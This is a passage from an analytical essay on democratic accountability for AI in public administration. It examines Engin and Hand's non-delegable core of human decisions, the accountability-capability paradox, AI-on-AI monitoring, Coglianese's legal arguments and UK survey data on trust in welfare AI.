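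Accountability is harder to separate from autonomy, because autonomy limits how accountability can be assigned. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues this mathematically for groups in which people and AI agents adapt to one another. It rates a group's combined autonomy from 0 to 1, and the higher the number, the less responsibility each member can properly bear. In an example about a near-future trading system, combined autonomy is 0.7, so each member of a loop of three can bear 0.3 of the responsibility. That leaves 0.1 that nobody can properly answer for. The limit for a loop of three is two-thirds, at which each member can bear a third of the responsibility. Above that limit, rearranging duties cannot close the gap.

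The result depends on the feedback loop between officials and the AI. In the model, full accountability is possible at any level of autonomy if officials review every output before acting and the AI doesn't adapt to them in the same cycle. But a caseworker with five minutes per file can meet the review condition, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

Engin and Hand have a partial answer, since they say that a shift on one dimension often spreads to the others. The dimensions can still be tracked separately, but "orthogonal" is too strong a word for them. A harder problem is that Engin draws accountability, like the other two dimensions, as a scale from human-dominant to AI-dominant. Authority can pass to software, but nobody can discipline software or vote it out. In the dispatch example, responsibility stays with people, but the number who share it changes, as does whether a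 complainant can find the right person.

### Legal certainty and the missing follow-up

Firms and public bodies want to know what the law requires of them, and thresholds that can move make this harder. Engin and Hand reply that dimensional governance offers a different kind of certainty. An organisation would know what regulators measure, where the thresholds are now, and the process for changing them, although it would not know that its system is permanently low-risk.

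That might satisfy a large bank with a compliance department. It works less well for a court, which has to decide whether a particular decision was lawful when it was made. Suppose the law required full review whenever more than 2 per cent of decisions were wrong. The invented benefits office could not tell from one week's sample whether the true rate was 1 or 3 per cent, so neither the office nor a claimant would know whether the law had required full review.

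Engin's hybrid scheme avoids much of this because the legal tiers stay fixed and only the oversight within them varies. But she also suggests that some countries could use HAIG instead of risk tiers to avoid frequent changes in legislation. A regulator, rather than the legislature, would then move the thresholds, and that is considerable power to give it when the measures don't exist yet.

The largest gap is in the evidence, because nobody has followed a set of systems over several years to see whether the thresholds predict where oversight fails. Engin wrote in 2025 that such longitudinal studies should come next, and in March 2026 she named their absence as the framework's main limitation. Her healthcare cases are real, but she fitted them to the thresholds afterwards, and almost any past failure will fit one of four broad thresholds. She responds that the framework generates propositions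 researchers can test. To test them, researchers would have to fix the measures and thresholds in advance, record where a few dozen public systems stand, and name the ones where they expect oversight to fail.

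## Which decisions does she say must stay with people, and what would earn public trust?

An organisation can use trust thresholds to decide when to change its oversight, but they don't rule out delegating any function to AI, and a system that performs well enough could in principle cross all four. In *The Non-Delegable Core*, Engin and Hand (2025) argue that some governance functions, which they call the non-delegable core, must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because democratic legitimacy requires it.

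### Why better AI does not remove the core

Engin and colleagues, who set out the reasoning for the core at length in 2026, leave open whether machines can match human judgement, so their argument does not depend on what machines lack. Many other objections to automated decisions lose force as the technology improves. For example, a better model may answer the complaint that software makes too many mistakes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's argument also depends on what machines lack. He said in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom.

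Engin and colleagues begin by separating answerability from accountability. A benefits system is answerable if officials can read its logs, inspect its logic and audit its performance. Only a person can be accountable, and only if others can sanction or remove them and their authority comes from the public. Traditionally, a civil servant acts for a minister, who answers to parliament, which answers to voters. If a program takes the civil servant's place as decision-maker, they argue, nobody has received that authority. Citizens also need a way to reach a person who can correct errors and take responsibility for them.

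They conclude that for certain decisions a person must be "present in the act of deciding", and that supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough. The premises don't depend on how capable the system is, so a more capable system cannot weaken the conclusion.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Engin and colleagues say themselves that ministers bore personal responsibility for every decision made under their authority, yet no minister can have seen more than a fraction of those decisions. They could reply that a civil servant did make each decision and could be disciplined for it. But accountability seems to require only a named person who answers for the result, and a head of department could answer for software too. They need another reason why a person must decide each case. The best one they offer is that some decisions can't be specified in advance,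 so someone has to respond to what a particular claimant says about her life. That reason covers fewer decisions than they want to reserve for people.

### Where the core begins

Engin and colleagues give four criteria for reserving a decision for people: fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, and context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify beforehand. Any one of them seems to be enough. Their examples of individual decisions to reserve are a bail decision, a child protection referral and a welfare determination.

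If every welfare eligibility decision belongs to the core, the invented benefits office with 10,000 decisions a week could not switch to checking samples. Spending half an hour on each decision would take 5,000 hours a week, or about 133 full-time officials, compared with about seven to review 500 cases with the same care. At five minutes per decision, 22 officials would be enough, but they would be in the same position as the caseworker with ninety files. Read literally, "coercive power" also covers tax demands, but Engin's own example of a move to sampling is a tax authority, and she and her co-authors do not reconcile the two.

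A narrower rule might work better. Officials would make every decision to refuse, stop or reclaim a payment, while software could grant straightforward claims. If three in ten decisions went against the claimant and each of those took half an hour, the office would need 40 officials. Software would still sometimes pay people too much, but an official would have to decide whether to demand the money back.

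Engin and colleagues leave it to later research to determine exactly which decisions in welfare, immigration and criminal justice must stay with people. They rely on existing constitutional and human rights traditions to identify fundamental rights, by which they mean rights whose violation cannot be adequately remedied afterwards. They do not say who should decide where the boundary lies, which is a serious gap because a department under pressure to cut staff has a strong incentive to reserve few decisions for people. The legislature seems the natural choice, since their argument rests on democratic authority.

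The 2026 paper also adds an aggregate level to the core. Removing one post from a platform rarely meets any of the four criteria, but millions of removals can narrow what the public is able to discuss. Similarly, a welfare system may disadvantage one group across many decisions that each look defensible. Engin and colleagues therefore ask for an institution that continuously monitors the whole pattern and has the power to correct it, rather than a person at every decision. This requirement is sound, because a claimant who appeals sees only her own case, but "non-delegable" is an odd name for it, since the platform may delegate every removal.

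### The accountability-capability paradox

Engin and Hand describe a paradox in which the more AI surpasses people, the less people can meaningfully oversee it. Good performance also strengthens the case for deferring to the system, and Engin and colleagues write that "deference in governing decisions is delegation by another name".

Other writers have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) focuses on how people lose their skills once a system takes over the work, as the housing officer would. In research described by Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that as AI becomes more reliable, it may become harder and more expensive for organisations to motivate people to oversee it. For example, if 2 per cent of the scores are wrong, the caseworker with ninety files sees nearly two bad ones a day. If 0.1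 per cent are wrong, she sees one about every eleven working days, so on most days careful checking will turn up nothing.

Weaker oversight doesn't have to mean more wronged claimants, though, if the system also makes fewer errors. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, so that 100 wrong decisions stand. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and reviewers who catch nothing, only 10 stand. Engin and Hand can answer that legitimacy depends on more than the number of errors. There is also a practical risk, because a software update that misreads one kind of payslip could wrong thousands of people at once, and staff who have stopped checking will be slow to notice.

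Robodebt is a poor example of the paradox, though Engin and colleagues use it as one. Its calculation was crude, so the system had not surpassed officials at anything when they gave up human review. Engin and colleagues do say that the mere perception of capability can create the same pressure. But if so, officials may hand authority to a bad system as readily as to a good one, and actual capability explains less than the paradox suggests.

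How widely the paradox applies depends on whether overseers must be as capable as what they oversee. Democracies already delegate power to unelected bodies such as central banks. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this works because elected bodies can monitor the delegate, judge its performance and take the power back, which they could hardly do with an AI that understood them far better than they understood it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) is more optimistic. Other branches of the American government also struggle to follow expert agencies, but courts keep those agencies accountable through "hard look" review, which examines whether an agency reasoned properly. Inspecting a model's internal workings, or the reasoning it writes out, might offer a fuller guarantee than anyone has about human agencies. If these techniques work,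 people could check a system without outperforming it. The legitimacy argument would still stand, because inspection only makes a system accountable.

### Machines that check machines

Engin and Hand object to having one AI system check another, as an office with too many decisions to review might do, because such hierarchies obscure responsibility and invite failure. Engin and colleagues add that this makes the chain of authorisation longer, but the chain still doesn't end with a person.

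The practical case for automated monitoring is the volume of decisions. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* asks who would review the additional decisions if use of a system grew a hundredfold. As one answer, SiliconANGLE (2026) describes tools that monitor other AI systems in real time for falling performance, shifts in bias and policy breaches, and pass serious risks to people.

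Engin and colleagues also want automated monitoring, provided that people make the judgements about accountability, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They reject only a series of automated checks that never reaches a person. They don't settle how much that person can know. If a monitor sends her 200 of 10,000 decisions, she never sees the other 9,800, and a monitor that relies on the same faulty earnings records as the eligibility system will miss the wrong refusals those records cause. The office would still need some random checks and a rule about who answers for the errors the monitor misses.

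Engin and Hand also propose two new institutions, AI audit courts and algorithmic juries, to help people and AI govern together without losing democratic legitimacy. The abstract of their paper doesn't specify the powers or membership of either, and neither is among the ten principles of 2026. An audit court would presumably need the power to demand records and suspend a system. "Algorithmic jury" could mean citizens who judge an algorithm or algorithms that judge a case. Only the first would fit Engin and Hand's objection to machines reviewing machines.

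### The argument that existing law can cope

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr asked whether American agencies could use machine learning to make rules and decide cases under existing legal doctrine. They examined four areas of doctrine: limits on delegating lawmaking power, the right to a fair procedure, protection against discrimination, and the duty to give reasons and disclose information. They concluded that machine learning, properly understood, "can comfortably fit" within them. They called legality only one test and accepted that some uses may need further safeguards, but they refused to rule out a government in which algorithms sometimes make key decisions.

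Coglianese gives two further arguments for this position. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, point out that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, so algorithms should fairly be compared with real officials rather than ideal ones. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions. This is plausible where the legislature has a clear aim, since an official may substitute her own views for that aim, while a program is built to meet the objective someone has set for it.

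Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection to reserving a core of decisions for people is that algorithms can be more consistent than bureaucracies and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept these gains, but reply that they improve what a system does without settling who answers for it. This refutes the claim that good outputs are enough, but it doesn't rule out letting a head of department answer for the program.

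The claim about faithful agents also depends on the legislature stating its aims precisely enough for a program to follow. A rule about last month's earnings may be precise enough, but "fit for work" isn't. Coglianese has the better argument for routine rules, and Engin for decisions where the law leaves room for judgment. In a summary of their article, Coglianese and Lehr themselves asked agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public, but this offers a claimant rather little if the official can't change the result.

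### Trust and trustworthiness

An agency that lets software decide still needs people to accept the arrangement. Engin defines trust as a person's willingness to rely on a system's outputs in a given context, and trustworthiness as the degree to which the system's technical characteristics justify that reliance. Trust may not match trustworthiness. For example, claimants may distrust an accurate eligibility program because nobody will hear their appeals, while staff may rely on a poor one because it has always seemed to work. Engin expects accountability mechanisms to align trust with trustworthiness.

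She also describes a secondary threshold between institutional and public trust. A welfare system that works in the back office needs only the institution's trust, but once it processes applications from citizens directly, it needs the public's trust too. At that point, Engin would have the agency explain the system in plain language, run transparent appeals and involve community groups.

This makes sense for public communication, but the right to appeal shouldn't depend on whether people can see the system, because a hidden score can also lead to someone losing a payment. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, only 18 per cent of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 93 per cent for driverless cars. When asked about this use, 59 per cent were concerned.

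In October and November 2024, 3,513 people across the UK answered the survey. They came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62 per cent of those invited took part. The researchers included extra people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the results to match the population. Concern about AI in welfare had risen from 44 per cent in the 2022/23 survey, although differences between the samples make that trend uncertain.

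### Transparency, participation and the right to challenge

Engin says public trust requires transparency suited to the audience and the system, participation by the people affected, and stronger rights to challenge outcomes where the AI has more authority. The survey broadly supports all three, but respondents seem to want less flexibility than she allows.

In the survey, 61 per cent of respondents said they would be more comfortable if they had information about how an AI system had reached a decision about them. Asked to weigh explanation against accuracy, 62 per cent wanted an explanation with every decision, and only 8 per cent thought accuracy more important. These answers are a problem for Engin's process to outcome threshold, beyond which people accept a partly opaque system because its results are good. An agency could meet her standards for that threshold and still not give most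 respondents the explanations they wanted.

Half of the respondents felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27 per cent felt they did. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports on a separate survey, in which 52 per cent wanted public bodies to consult the public before introducing AI and one in five would leave the decision to experts. Neither result shows what kind of participation would satisfy people, but a consultation held after the department has signed the contract would give them little influence.

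The right to challenge had the most support of the three, with 65 per cent saying appeal procedures would make them more comfortable. Engin's idea that this right should grow with the system's authority might work like this in a benefits office. If software only copies figures from payslips, the claimant can have them corrected. If it scores her claim, she can see the score and respond before an official decides. If it refuses the claim, an official must reconsider the case from the start, perhaps while payments continue.

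But it is hard to decide how much authority the system has. On paper, the caseworker with ninety files makes every decision herself, so her claimants would get the weaker right even though the score effectively decides their cases. A claimant wrongly refused by an overworked official also needs an appeal as much as one refused by software. It would be safer to give everyone a full appeal against a harmful decision, and to add further rights, such as access to the score, as the software's influence grows.

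These survey figures measure comfort, which is closer to trust than to trustworthiness. Respondents could choose as many measures as they liked and did not have to weigh them against cost or delay. An appeal procedure might reassure people and still correct very few wrong decisions. To show whether it works, an agency would have to publish how many appeals succeed, how long they take and, hardest to measure, how many people with a good case never appeal.

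The results also give some support to the non-delegable core. Sixty-three per cent were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, and 37 per cent said that humans should make such decisions. But the survey had no question about which decisions people would reserve for humans, so it can't show whether the public would draw the boundary where Engin and her co-authors do.

### Personal service and equal treatment

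In 2024, Engin described a conflict between personalised public services and equal treatment. Governments standardised their services partly because they had limited resources and had to serve large groups. She warns that too much personalisation may erode democratic principles, while too little may waste resources and lose public trust. She wants a balance reached through continuous dialogue.

Equal treatment does not mean identical treatment, however. A disabled claimant may receive more than others under a published rule that applies to everyone in her position. A difference conflicts with equal treatment when the reason for it is hidden or isn't recognised by law. Suppose two people lose the same job on the same day. A system offers one of them a training course because it predicts that she will finish it, and offers the other nothing because people with his work history tended to drop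 out. Even if she is more likely to finish, he has lost an opportunity because of what other people did.

The survey suggests that the public worries at least as much about the opposite failure. Sixty per cent were concerned that AI in welfare decisions would not account for individual differences, and the same share feared that officials would rely on it too heavily over their professional judgement. But 39 per cent thought it would be less likely than welfare officers to discriminate. People apparently want an agency to consider their circumstances without favouring some people over others, and a prediction about people with similar records may not meet either demand.

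Deciding which differences between people should count, such as whether a work history may affect access to training, is a choice about what the state owes people, and better prediction cannot settle it. By Engin's reasoning, someone the public can remove from office should make that choice. An agency could then publish the permitted reasons and check across all its decisions whether the software was using others.
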